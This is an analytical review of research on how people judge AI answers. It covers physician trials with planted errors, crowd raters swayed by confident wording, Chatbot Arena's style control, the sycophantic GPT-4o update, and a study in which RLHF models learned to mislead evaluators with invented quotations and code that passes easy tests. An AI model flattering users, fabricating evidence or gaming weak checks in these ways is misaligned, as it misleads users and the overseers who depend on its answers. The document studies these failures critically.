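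Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from graded the reasoning, giving credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The group with unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average and the group with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the group with unaltered advice and 76.1% in the group with planted errors.

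These averages understate the effect of an individual error, because half of the recommendations in the second group were sound. If that group did as well as the other on the three unaltered cases, it must have scored about 62% on the three altered ones to average 73.3%. The adjusted difference gives a score of about 57%. The averages also include participants who didn't read the advice. NEJM Clinician, a medical news service, reports that roughly 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT.

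Qazi and colleagues conclude that the wrong recommendations reduced performance by inducing automation bias. But the trial had no group working without ChatGPT, so the gap between the two groups may have two causes. Wrong recommendations may have misled some physicians who would have found the right diagnosis alone. Others may have been unable to find it alone and scored lower because they did not receive the correct answer that ChatGPT gave the other group. Those physicians were not necessarily biased. How much each cause contributed depends on how well these physicians would have done without help.

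*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* (2025) reports an earlier trial, also in Pakistan and with a similar format, in which trained physicians scored 42.6% with conventional resources and 71.4% when they could also use a language model. If the later trial's physicians would also have scored about 42.6% without ChatGPT, they did better on the altered cases with its wrong recommendations than they would have with none. The loss of correct advice could then explain the whole gap. Wrong recommendations might still be useful on balance because the graders also gave credit for evidence and next steps, which a recommendation can get partly right even if its diagnosis is wrong.

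The two trials may not be directly comparable, though. Physicians with unaltered advice scored 13.5 points higher in the later trial, so the cases may have been easier or the participants stronger. If unaided physicians would also have scored 13.5 points higher, their score would have been about 56%, roughly equal to the estimate for the altered cases. Wrong advice would then, again, have done little or no net harm.

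A different trial, by Goh and colleagues, suggests the opposite. Sánchez reports that its 50 physicians scored a median of 76% when they could use GPT-4 and 74% when they could not. If correct advice also raised the scores of the physicians in Pakistan by only two points, wrong advice would account for nearly all of the drop in their scores. The estimated harm from wrong advice therefore ranges from almost nothing to almost the entire gap, depending on which earlier trial supplies the missing comparison.

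Other experiments suggest that at least some of the doctors were probably misled. In Goddard's study, general practitioners gave up right answers they had already written down. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals who were significantly less accurate with wrong AI advice than with no advice. In the Pakistan trial, trained physicians who were free to ignore a language model did worse when its recommendations contained errors. The 14-point difference does not measure automation bias. It also does not show whether the training helped, because, as Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group.

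A later trial provides more direct evidence that physicians accept mistakes they could have avoided. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on benchmarks and a rating of each recommendation, based on the judgement of three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. Both groups had access to the same recommendations, so the difference cannot be explained by one group having lost useful advice. Some physicians in the other group had evidently accepted advice they would have improved on if something had made them doubt it. It is less clear how many could have found the errors without the ratings,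 because the ratings also showed physicians where to look.

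## Paid raters who mark confident and polished answers as correct

The physicians in these trials had a case to solve and could treat the model's text as advice. A paid rater gets only the text and has to judge whether it is right, often without knowing much about the subject. Researchers have tested in several experiments whether raters judge an answer by how confident it sounds or how well it is written.

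### Cautious and assertive answers

For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo recruited crowd workers on Prolific to rate answers from several language models. The prompts asked for news summaries, product descriptions or how-to instructions. One group of workers gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 5. A second group marked whether each answer contained any of a list of errors, such as refusals, repetition and false statements. The researchers instructed the second group to check facts on Wikipedia or Google.

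In a first round of 900 answers, refusals lowered the overall score most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of information in the request lowered it much less. The researchers also mixed in answers that a model had written for a different prompt. Workers rightly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked them as factually wrong more often, even though an off-topic statement can be true. Their general impression of an answer seems to have influenced their judgment of its facts.

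The researchers then tried to change that impression by adding hidden instructions that told the models to write in a particular style. For assertive answers, a model had to write persuasively, as if it were very knowledgeable about the topic. For cautious answers, it had to sound defensive and uncertain, as if unfamiliar with the topic. A third instruction asked for simple words, as if for a child, and a fourth asked for long words and technical terms. Together with a fifth set that had no style instruction, there were 1,500 answers.

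Because a style instruction can also change how many mistakes a model makes, the researchers labeled 300 of the answers themselves, more carefully, to estimate the true error rates.

| Style of answer | Factual error, according to workers | Factual error, according to researchers | Minimum share of wrong answers that workers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 43% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 79% |
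| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 91% |
| Simple words | 5.1% | 25.0% | 80% |
| Complex words | 4.4% | 18.6% | 76% |

The last column is calculated from the other two and is a lower limit on the false positive rate. If every assertive answer the workers marked did contain a factual error, they caught 2.2 of every 24.6 wrong ones and missed 91%. If some of their marks were false alarms, they missed even more. False alarms can be common in this kind of work. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), researchers rechecked 108 errors crowd workers had marked in another task and judged only 45.3% of the marks correct.

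Workers probably missed most of the wrong answers in every style except the cautious one, where they missed at least 43%. They also often overlooked assertive answers that misrepresented the request. They marked 2.6% of assertive answers for this error, while the researchers marked 19.3%. For cautious answers, the figures were 8.5% and 14.6%. Complex language did not make workers more lenient the way assertive language did, as they marked about as many factual errors in complex answers as in simple ones.

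The effort of looking things up can explain part of this, but workers also missed repetition in assertive answers, which they could have found just by reading. They marked repetition in 1.2% of these answers, while the researchers marked it in 10.5%.

The experiment is weaker evidence about tone than the table suggests. Judging from the percentages, the assertive set had only 14 wrong answers out of 57 and the cautious set had 6 out of 48, so the true error rates may not differ. The researchers also had a hypothesis when they labeled the answers, and they describe their labels as not strictly unbiased.

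The assertive instruction also hardly changed the tone. A third group of workers rated the assertiveness of these answers at 3.73 out of 5, compared with 3.58 for answers without an instruction and 2.83 for cautious ones. Most of the contrast therefore comes from the cautious answers, which also differed in content. The models refused 24% of requests when told to be cautious and 3.5% when given no style instruction. The researchers left refusals out of the error comparison, but the remaining cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer factual claims. For example, one model, asked for a sloe gin recipe, replied that it didn't know much about sloe gin and explained how to make ordinary gin, so a worker who marks that answer down is reacting to its content as well as its tone.

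### Three other experiments from 2023

For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained small open models on conversations with ChatGPT. They then asked 71 crowd workers to compare these models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without revealing which was which. The workers rated about 70% of the best small model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

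The new models had learned ChatGPT's style. GPT-4 judged 57% of their answers to be authoritative in tone before training and 98% after. When ChatGPT used a list, the new models also used one 81% of the time, up from 13% before training. Their factual knowledge had not improved. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the larger model's score fell from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31.

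Gudibande and her or his colleagues' explanation is that a confident, well-structured answer easily deceives workers who lack expertise or time.

That fits the results, but the evidence is indirect. The workers and the factual test used different prompts, and nobody labeled the 255 pairs of answers for accuracy. The new models were also much better at following instructions, which is a good reason to rate them higher. So the 70% is not a false positive rate, but it does show that crowd comparisons can miss a gap in knowledge that a simple factual test exposes.

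Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, tested how raters weigh polish against accuracy. They had GPT-4 write 12 versions of its answers to 40 general questions, some with planted factual errors and others with correct facts but bad grammar. The major errors were obvious, such as a recommendation to drink ten cups of coffee a day to relieve stress. A total of 377 crowd workers compared the versions in pairs, and 20 better-educated raters, all with at least a master's degree, judged a sample of 200 pairs.

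Wu and Aji report the results as Elo ratings, a system from chess that uses the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale. The ratings can be converted back into each correct version's expected score against a well-written answer of about 100 words with major factual errors, counting a tie as half a win.

| Correct version | Expected score with crowd workers | Expected score with better-educated raters |
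|---|---|---|
| Well written, about 100 words | 59% | 83% |
| Ungrammatical, about 100 words | 49% | 78% |
| Well written, about 50 words | 42% | 69% |

For the crowd workers, bad grammar cancelled out the advantage of being right. The better-educated raters also marked answers down for bad grammar and brevity, but still clearly preferred the correct ones. They were not specialists in the subjects, so the difference may be due more to care than to knowledge.

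Some of the crowd workers' errors were probably random. The workers gave all 12 versions similar ratings, as people would if they often chose without reading closely. Asking them about accuracy alone did not help much. Short correct answers got a rating of 963, and short answers with major errors got 955.

Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, gave 12 programmers, mostly students, pairs of answers to programming questions. One answer in each pair came from the free version of ChatGPT and the other from a person on the website Stack Overflow. The participants had 20 minutes and could search the web and run code. All of them tested part of at least one answer, but they still failed to recognize wrong answers 39% of the time.

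The participants preferred the human answer 65% of the time and gave ChatGPT lower marks for correctness (3.21 out of 5, compared with 4.41). They correctly guessed which answer came from ChatGPT 81% of the time. Like Skitka's students, they rated the machine below the alternative but still missed its mistakes.

When the researchers asked why, seven of the 12 mentioned ChatGPT's logical explanations and its thorough, readable answers. Six mentioned a lack of expertise, but participants' self-reported familiarity with a topic was not significantly related to the errors they missed. With so few participants, the study could easily have overlooked a relation. The researchers did not vary the polish of the answers, so nobody knows how many of the same errors the programmers would have caught in plainer text. ChatGPT was also wrong on five of the eight questions, far more often than a current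 model would be on similar ones.

### Later tests

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) ran the clearest later test of tone in *Critical or Compliant?*, keeping the claims the same and changing only the wording. They showed 800 crowd workers one item each: a picture, a short description of a social situation, and a model's moral verdict with its reasoning. In some items the reasoning was sound. In others, the researchers had removed a necessary step, added a contradiction or inserted an invented detail. They then chose at random whether the wording was hedged ("might", "perhaps"), neutral or confident ("definitely", "obvious").

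Workers reported an error in 50.4% of items with hedged wording, 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident wording. These averages appear to include items with sound reasoning, where workers raised a false alarm 15.5% of the time. Part of the ten-point gap between hedged and confident wording may therefore come from fewer false alarms. But the effect was strongest for missing steps, so confident wording probably made workers miss some real errors. Confident wording did not change how much workers said they trusted the model, which is another reason to doubt that trust ratings can reveal over-acceptance.

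Tone mattered less than the verdict. Workers caught 55% of the contradictions when the model's verdict matched the benchmark's, which reflects what most annotators thought, and 82% when it did not. But they also reported errors in 27% of the sound explanations when the verdicts differed, compared with 4% when they matched. This looks like confirmation bias, since people seem to have examined the reasoning more critically when they disliked the conclusion.

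Tone may matter even less in medical advice. In the study *But it sounded confident*, whether a chatbot phrased its health advice confidently or tentatively had little effect on participants' perceptions. They generally thought the chatbot sounded confident either way, so the tentative wording may have been too weak to test whether tone matters.

There is less evidence about experts. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) reports that most of the domain experts in a study of scholarly question answering said they preferred a system that admits its limits to one that attempts an unreliable answer. Hosking's crowd workers gave cautious answers the lowest overall scores, an average of 2.95 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for assertive ones. Experts may therefore penalize caution less, but stated preferences are weak evidence of how people rate answers.

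Confident wording thus still influenced crowd workers in a better-controlled experiment, though modestly. Park and colleagues used explanations from GPT-4V, a 2023 model, and none of these studies varied the tone of answers from a leading 2026 model and had specialists mark the errors. It is still unknown how strongly tone affects the lawyers and doctors whom AI companies now hire.

### Tone as a reasonable clue

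Raters who judge answers by tone may be making sensible use of limited information. Suppose that 20% of a model's answers are wrong, and that it hedges in 60% of its wrong answers and 30% of its right ones. A hedged answer is then wrong 33% of the time and a confident one 12.5% of the time, so a rater who can't check either is right to be more suspicious of the hedged answer.

Confidence stops being a useful clue if training makes the model sound confident all the time. A confident answer is then wrong 20% of the time, but a rater who relies on past experience will still expect 12.5%. Something similar may have happened with Gudibande's models, which used an authoritative tone in 98% of their answers, whether right or wrong. In the small sample from Hosking's experiment, assertive answers were also no more accurate than the others.

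*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants read an AI system's messages about where it had placed puzzle pieces and judged whether the moves were correct. They accepted 78.3% of wrong moves when the messages were generic and 36.4% when the messages included hedges. The researchers had used the correct answers to decide where to hedge, so a hedged tone was a reliable warning. In another version, the hedges depended on the model's own uncertainty, which was only weakly related to its errors. These hedges made participants more suspicious, and they accepted 50.2% of wrong moves, but unlike with the reliable hedges, they did not get much better at telling right moves from wrong ones.

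Relying on an answer's tone can count as automation bias, even when it is reasonable, if the rater could have checked the answer. Hosking's workers had web access and instructions to use it, although their pay suggests that they typically spent under three minutes on each pair of answers. Verdicts based only on tone are also of little use to a developer, because a reward model can detect tone in the text without a human rater.

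A test of how tone affects raters has to keep the answer's length, claims and stated author the same. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) reports that people judge flawed arguments differently depending on who supposedly wrote them. Hiding the source is often not enough. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, which compared physicians' and a chatbot's advice on medicines, evaluators recognized at least 98.6% of the chatbot's answers. Comparing two versions of the same machine-written text is safer.

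Hedges and confident phrases also need separate tests. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), researchers edited each separately in scientific papers and had language models review the edited versions. More hedging consistently lowered the scores, while more confident phrases did not reliably raise them. Human raters showed a similar pattern in Hosking's overall scores, where the cautious instruction lowered the average by 0.80 points and the assertive one raised it by only 0.09.

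The set needs correct answers too, because a hesitant tone might just make raters reject more answers, right or wrong. The gold labels should come from people who have not seen the different versions, and even these labels need checking. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) cites an earlier project that rechecked 80 examples on which its three best automatic measures had all disagreed with the human label, and found that the human label was wrong in 35 of them.

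Park and colleagues met several of these conditions, but their results still fit both readings. Each worker saw only one item and could not know that the researchers had assigned the tone at random. An experimenter could tell half the raters that the wording is unrelated to accuracy and let them practice on examples with the answers revealed. Raters who had been using tone as a reasonable clue should then stop. If they still approve confidently worded errors more often than other errors, they are showing a bias. Recording which sources they open would also help to show whether a confident tone makes them less likely to check.

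## Public votes and thumbs-up ratings of chatbots

Ordinary users rate chatbots too, without pay and mostly without instructions. Some vote on public comparison sites, and others click a thumbs up or thumbs down under an answer they have just received. Developers use both kinds of rating to decide which model to release, and sometimes to train the next one.

### How Chatbot Arena ranks models

University researchers launched the best-known comparison site, Chatbot Arena, in May 2023, and a company called Arena now runs it. A visitor types a prompt, and the site picks two models to answer it, labeled only A and B. The visitor then votes that A is better, B is better, the two are tied, or both are bad (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. According to Arena, people had cast more than 82 million votes on the site by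 June 2026.

Hiding the models' names keeps their reputations out of the vote, but voters aren't asked to check the answers. They write their own prompts, so some already know the right answer and others have no way to judge whether a response is correct. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) found in *Chatbot Arena* that the public's votes agreed well with expert raters' votes, though the two groups may share some biases.

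The site turns votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula, which developers also use for reward models, and then rescales the scores. According to *RSI Arena* (2026), a project that uses the same method, a model with a 100-point lead over another should win 64% of the votes between them.

### Holding style constant

A high score may reflect better content, better presentation or both. In August 2024, the site's operators introduced a correction called style control, which LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes. If models A and B have strengths a and b, the chance that A wins a vote is

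1 / (1 + e^(b − a − s)),

where s is the advantage that A gets from its style. To calculate s, the operators compare the two answers' length and their numbers of lists, headings and bold passages. They divide each difference by the total for both answers, so 40 words against 20 counts as a large gap and 520 against 500 as a tiny one. After putting the four differences on a common scale, they multiply each by a weight and add up the results.

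The operators estimate the weights and the models' strengths together from the same votes. In 2024, the weights were 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If two models are equally strong, the one with a one-unit advantage in length should win 56% of the votes.

Suppose that A wins 54% of its votes against B, and that A's answers are always 1.5 units longer but otherwise have the same style. The extra length accounts for 0.37 in the formula, or 65 points on the site's scale, which is more than A's lead.

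| | A's lead over B | Votes A should win |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 28 points | 54% |
| Length held constant | −37 points | 45% |

A therefore ranks above B in the raw table and below it in the style-controlled one. In real data, the length gap varies from prompt to prompt, which makes it possible to separate A's strength from the effect of length.

Style control changed some real rankings considerably. It counts markdown, the symbols that produce headings, lists and bold text, separately from length.

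| Model | Raw rank | Length held constant | Markdown held constant | Both held constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Length has by far the largest weight, but Claude 3 Opus gained more places from the markdown correction than from the length correction. One reason is that the features overlap. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so the weight for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111 when the operators left length out of the calculation.

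Style control can also attribute the effects of content to style, because the regression does not include content. LMSYS points out that a step-by-step answer may be both longer and better, in which case the regression will attribute some of its quality to length. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of a French voting site, makes a similar point about completeness and concludes that a model's fall after style control does not prove that voters had overrated it. The study recommends showing voters the same content with different formatting, much as Park and colleagues varied only the tone of an explanation.

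The size of the effect is also uncertain. *RSI Arena* estimated the weight for length at 0.169 in one stage of its voting and 0.394 in another. The first estimate was compatible with no effect.

Even a proven taste for long, well-formatted answers would not show that voters accept errors, because the votes come without gold labels.

### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and announced an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" (quoted in Willison, 2025). This version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Many people assumed it was the model they could download, but when they tried the released version, it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers that voters had seen.

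The site, then called LMArena, published the results of more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles and added the released version to the ranking. In a statement that Willison reproduces, it said that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It also promised to change its rules. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reported that the released version was in 32nd place by April 11.

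Length and markdown seem to explain little of the 30-place gap between the two versions, since style control moved the experimental version only from second to fifth place, according to The Decoder. The rest could come from emoji and a friendlier tone, which style control did not cover at the time, or from real differences in how well the two versions answered. Arena published a correction for emoji and positive or negative tone the same month, but warned that a positive tone might go along with better answers.

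Developers can also appeal to voters without training a model for that purpose. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on LMArena before releasing Llama 4. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for.

Choosing the best of many variants inflates the winner's score even if all of them are equally good. In its reply, the site mentions margins of error of roughly 20 points for some scores. With margins of that size, the luckiest of 27 equal variants would score about 20 points too high on average. New votes after the release would remove the effect of luck but not a real advantage in pleasing voters, because if some variants have a more likeable style, the developer will tend to pick one of those, and new voters will like it too.

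### Changes to the ranking since 2025

Arena made style control the default view of its text ranking in May 2025. Since September 2025, it has labeled a score preliminary if the votes come from anonymous testing before release, and it removes the label once enough new votes come in. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, requires developers who want a score published before a model's release to confirm in writing that the public will get the identical model. If the released model differs, Arena takes the score down until it can test the model again. Developers may still test several variants anonymously.

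Arena has also found signs of careless voting. In March 2026, it began turning 10% of ordinary chats with a single model into comparisons between two. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that people voting in the middle of a chat favored the answer on the left, as well as models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. An answer's position has nothing to do with its quality, so the preference for the left suggests that some people voted without properly reading both answers. Arena could correct for this preference because it records which answer was on the left, but correcting for votes for wrong answers would require somebody to find out which answers were wrong.

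In July 2026, Arena started to do this with AI. Its system takes a random sample of votes and extracts the claims in each answer that it can check on the web. AI agents with search access then estimate how likely each claim is to be true. When Arena announced the system, it had checked more than two million claims, including over 1.3 million from about 130,000 text comparisons. About 87% of the claims in the text comparisons were true. Models that voters preferred were only slightly more factual than others, and most of the top models lost points as Arena gave accuracy more weight.

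This is closer to a gold label than anything the votes provide, but it doesn't give a false positive rate. Arena compares models' overall scores, and a weak relation between popularity and accuracy doesn't show how often voters chose the less accurate of two answers. Voters also may not always have had an error-free answer to choose. Text answers contained five checkable claims on average. If each claim has a 13% chance of being false, independently of the others, an answer with five claims has an even chance of containing at least one error, and both answers will contain errors in a quarter of comparisons.

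A voter can also have good reasons to prefer the less accurate answer. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* calls its accuracy checks very pedantic and notes that the easiest way to avoid false claims is to make no claims. Arena therefore gives accuracy a 25% weight in the combined ranking, which users have to turn on.

Votes now matter well beyond the public ranking. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that Arena's paid evaluation service reached $100 million in annualized revenue in June 2026. Arena shares conversations from tests of unreleased models with the developers so that they can improve the models. Since July 2026, it has also offered rankings by reward models built on millions of votes, according to its *Product Changelog*. A mistake that many voters share could therefore affect a model's rank even if no person reads its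 answers.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

A thumbs-up rating contains less information than an Arena vote. The user knows which product the answer came from and has no other answer to compare it with.

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on April 27 to reduce the problem, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

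OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It adds that user feedback can favor agreeable answers.

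Adding a new signal can change which reply gets the higher reward, even if the old signal stays the same. Suppose the main signal scores a candid reply 0.2 points above a flattering one, while user ratings put the flattering reply 0.3 points ahead. If the developer takes a weighted average of the two, the flattering reply gets the higher reward once user ratings have more than 40% of the weight.

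OpenAI's tests did not prevent the release of a sycophantic model. The model did well on sets of test questions, but none of OpenAI's release tests looked specifically for sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it was testing the model with the same kind of feedback it had used in training. If users reward flattery, such a trial will make a flattering model look better.

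Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. They did not specifically report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The testers were at least partly independent of the user ratings, which may be why they noticed something the trial had not shown.

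The episode doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up data. OpenAI had also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and how it drew on recent data, and the company thought each change might have contributed. Its explanation was an early assessment and did not compare versions trained with and without the ratings.

Users can approve of a flattering reply without deferring to the machine. If a user describes a reckless plan and gives the model a thumbs up for praising it, that looks more like confirmation bias than automation bias, because the idea came from the user, who might have been just as pleased to hear the same thing from a friend. Much flattery also contains no factual claim that the user could have checked. Users might come to trust a model that keeps agreeing with them and stop checking its other answers, which would be automation bias,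 but a count of thumbs up can't show this.

OpenAI said afterwards that it would test for sycophancy before releases and would hold back a model over problems with its behavior even if user trials looked good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term user satisfaction more weight. Giving it more weight may help where users tire of the praise or come to regret a decision that the model encouraged. It will do less about wrong answers, because a user who never discovers the mistake has no reason to become dissatisfied.

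## Whether training on human approval makes wrong answers more convincing

Many users noticed the flattery in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. Training on human approval might also have a less noticeable effect, which is to make wrong answers more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by having people judge answers from models before and after RLHF. They call the effect "unintended sophistry", since the models' developers did not aim for it.

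Other researchers had built misleading models on purpose, for instance by telling a model to deceive people or by training it to write subtly vulnerable code. Those experiments could not show whether ordinary training also makes models misleading.

### Three rewards

The experiment depends on distinguishing three rewards. The true reward records whether an answer matches the gold label. The human reward is the verdict of one person with limited time. The training reward is an automatic substitute for that verdict, usually a reward model, and is the only one used to train the language model.

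In reward hacking, a model learns to raise its training reward without doing what the developer wanted. People often notice this immediately. For example, a model trained to score well on ROUGE, an automatic measure of summary quality, wrote barely readable summaries. Tricks that also fool people are harder to learn, because the model gets no feedback from the people who will judge it later. But a reward model fitted to hurried raters may share their weaknesses. If it does, training is likely to raise approval more than accuracy and lead people to accept a larger share of the wrong answers.

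### The tasks and the evaluators

One task was reading comprehension, with questions from the QuALITY dataset about passages that average about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Wen and colleagues kept two answers to each question, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to pick one and argue for it. The gold labels came from three to five people who worked without a time limit.

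In the other task, the model wrote a Python program to solve a problem from the APPS dataset. The program counted as correct only if it passed every test for that problem, and problems had 34 tests on average. Both tasks used small open models with about seven billion parameters, Llama 2 for reading and Deepseek-Coder for programming.

For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. A task-specific one learned from people's verdicts on 8,525 answers with arguments from an earlier experiment. A general one learned from 38,716 comparisons made by visitors to Chatbot Arena.

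The researchers did not have enough human verdicts to train a reward model for programming. In a pilot study, people checking programs wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each, so the researchers rewarded the model for any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. Evaluators' later verdicts correlated more strongly with this reward (0.59) than with actual correctness (0.49). The correlation between one person's verdicts and another's was only slightly higher, at 0.63. But no human approval went directly into the programming model's training, so this part of the experiment shows what happens when a developer imitates raters' habits.

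The researchers hired 35 evaluators for the reading task through the freelancing site Upwork, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students. They had three minutes per question and could see the passage on the same screen as the model's argument. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering evaluated the programs. They had ten minutes each and could write and run their own tests. No evaluator knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF, or saw the same question twice.

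These evaluators were probably more careful than average. The researchers started with 45 readers and 20 programmers and dropped the weakest after a practice round, particularly readers who blindly agreed with the model. Ordinary raters might therefore approve even more wrong answers.

Readers earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for any other. Programmers' pay also depended on how confident they said they were:

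| Stated confidence in the verdict | Pay if right | Pay if wrong | Average pay with an even chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $9 | $1 | $5 |
| 75% | $4 | $2 | $3 |
| Unsure | $2 | $2 | $2 |

Someone with no idea whether a program worked would earn the most by claiming to be certain. Wen and colleagues deliberately discouraged people from answering "unsure", and they warn against treating the stated confidence as a true probability. Approving and rejecting paid the same, so nobody had a financial reason to favor approval.

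### More approval without more accuracy

RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but it made people approve their answers more often. The evaluators also made more mistakes.

| | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
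| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators ended up doing worse than if they had tossed a coin.

The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in question difficulty cannot explain the increases. Each setting had about 100 such questions. If each answer received one verdict, the margin of error on each increase is about 13 percentage points, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but chance is unlikely to have produced all three increases.

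Error rates rose for 71% of the evaluators with the task-specific reward model, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming, so a few gullible evaluators don't explain the result either. The statistical evidence is weakest for programming (p = 0.049), which had only ten evaluators.

Evaluators checked the model's work as much after RLHF as before, but approved more wrong answers. Readers used the full three minutes with both versions of the model. Programmers spent slightly longer on programs the model wrote after RLHF, 558 seconds on average compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied. In the cockpit experiments, by contrast, people made errors partly because they checked less.

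Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on the true reward and had people judge the answers to a subset of 160 questions. Accuracy improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the other rewards. This suggests that the imperfect reward, rather than reinforcement learning alone, caused most of the effect. The comparison is harder to interpret for the reading questions, because the true reward depended only on the chosen answer and not on the quality of the argument. The model's arguments were often unconvincing, and many evaluators chose "not sure", which the researchers counted as a rejection.

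That way of counting also affects the main result, because moving someone from "not sure" to 75% confidence in a wrong answer was enough to raise the false positive rate. After RLHF, readers also approved more wrong answers with 100% confidence. Programmers mostly moved toward 75%, perhaps because they knew that a difficult program might always contain another bug.

It is harder to say how much of this is automation bias. At 250 words a minute, a 5,000-token passage takes about a quarter of an hour to read, so evaluators could read perhaps a fifth of it within the time limit. Many of their errors, before and after RLHF, must reflect a lack of time. The increase in errors has a different cause, since the time limit stayed the same and the model's arguments changed. The study had no group that judged the two options without the model's argument, so it measures how much more convincing the arguments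 became, but not how much evaluators deferred to them to begin with.

### How the wrong answers persuaded people

The evaluators' written reasons for their verdicts helped the researchers work out what had changed. On the reading task, the model made up evidence both before and after RLHF, but it became better at it. One question was about who would benefit if funding shifted toward open-access journals. Before RLHF, the model defended the wrong answer with a general and rather muddled argument about publishers' costs. Afterwards, it defended the same answer with invented quotations full of economic statistics. An evaluator agreed because the "statement and statistics" supported the answer. This looks like a commission error, since the real passage was on the same screen.

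In other cases the quotations were real but selective, which would have misled even an evaluator who looked them up. The arguments also became more consistent, and their faulty reasoning about causes became subtler. Before RLHF, the model sometimes switched partway through from defending one option to defending the other, which gave evaluators an easy reason to reject its argument.

After RLHF, the wrong programs changed in ways that defeated the evaluators' usual checks. Evaluators often looked first for code that would crash on unusual input, such as an instruction to read past the end of a list. The new programs contained fewer of these obvious mistakes. They were also harder to read, with more complicated loops and conditions and fewer separate functions, so evaluators relied more on running tests. Wrong programs from before RLHF typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but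 some from after RLHF passed all three to five tests.

In one example, the program written before RLHF passed 58.3% of the full set of tests, and the program written after it passed 26.8%. The evaluator caught the better program's mistake but approved the worse program. Training on the two easiest tests had favored programs that worked on the kind of simple input people tried.

An automatic warning might have helped people do better, so Wen and colleagues tested a detector that uses a model's internal activity. On a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, the detector had scored bad programs above good ones 99.3% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. On programs from their own RLHF model, it did little better than guessing. A detector that works on deliberate sabotage may therefore miss errors that ordinary training has made more convincing.

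### The missing stories

Wen and colleagues described their training as standard, but Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute this. They ran the experiment's code for the reading task with the general reward model. At first, as in the original experiment, the training reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models had also learned to give the same letter, A or B, in about 98% of their answers. Even the starting model that Wen and colleagues had released chose B 88.5% of the time.

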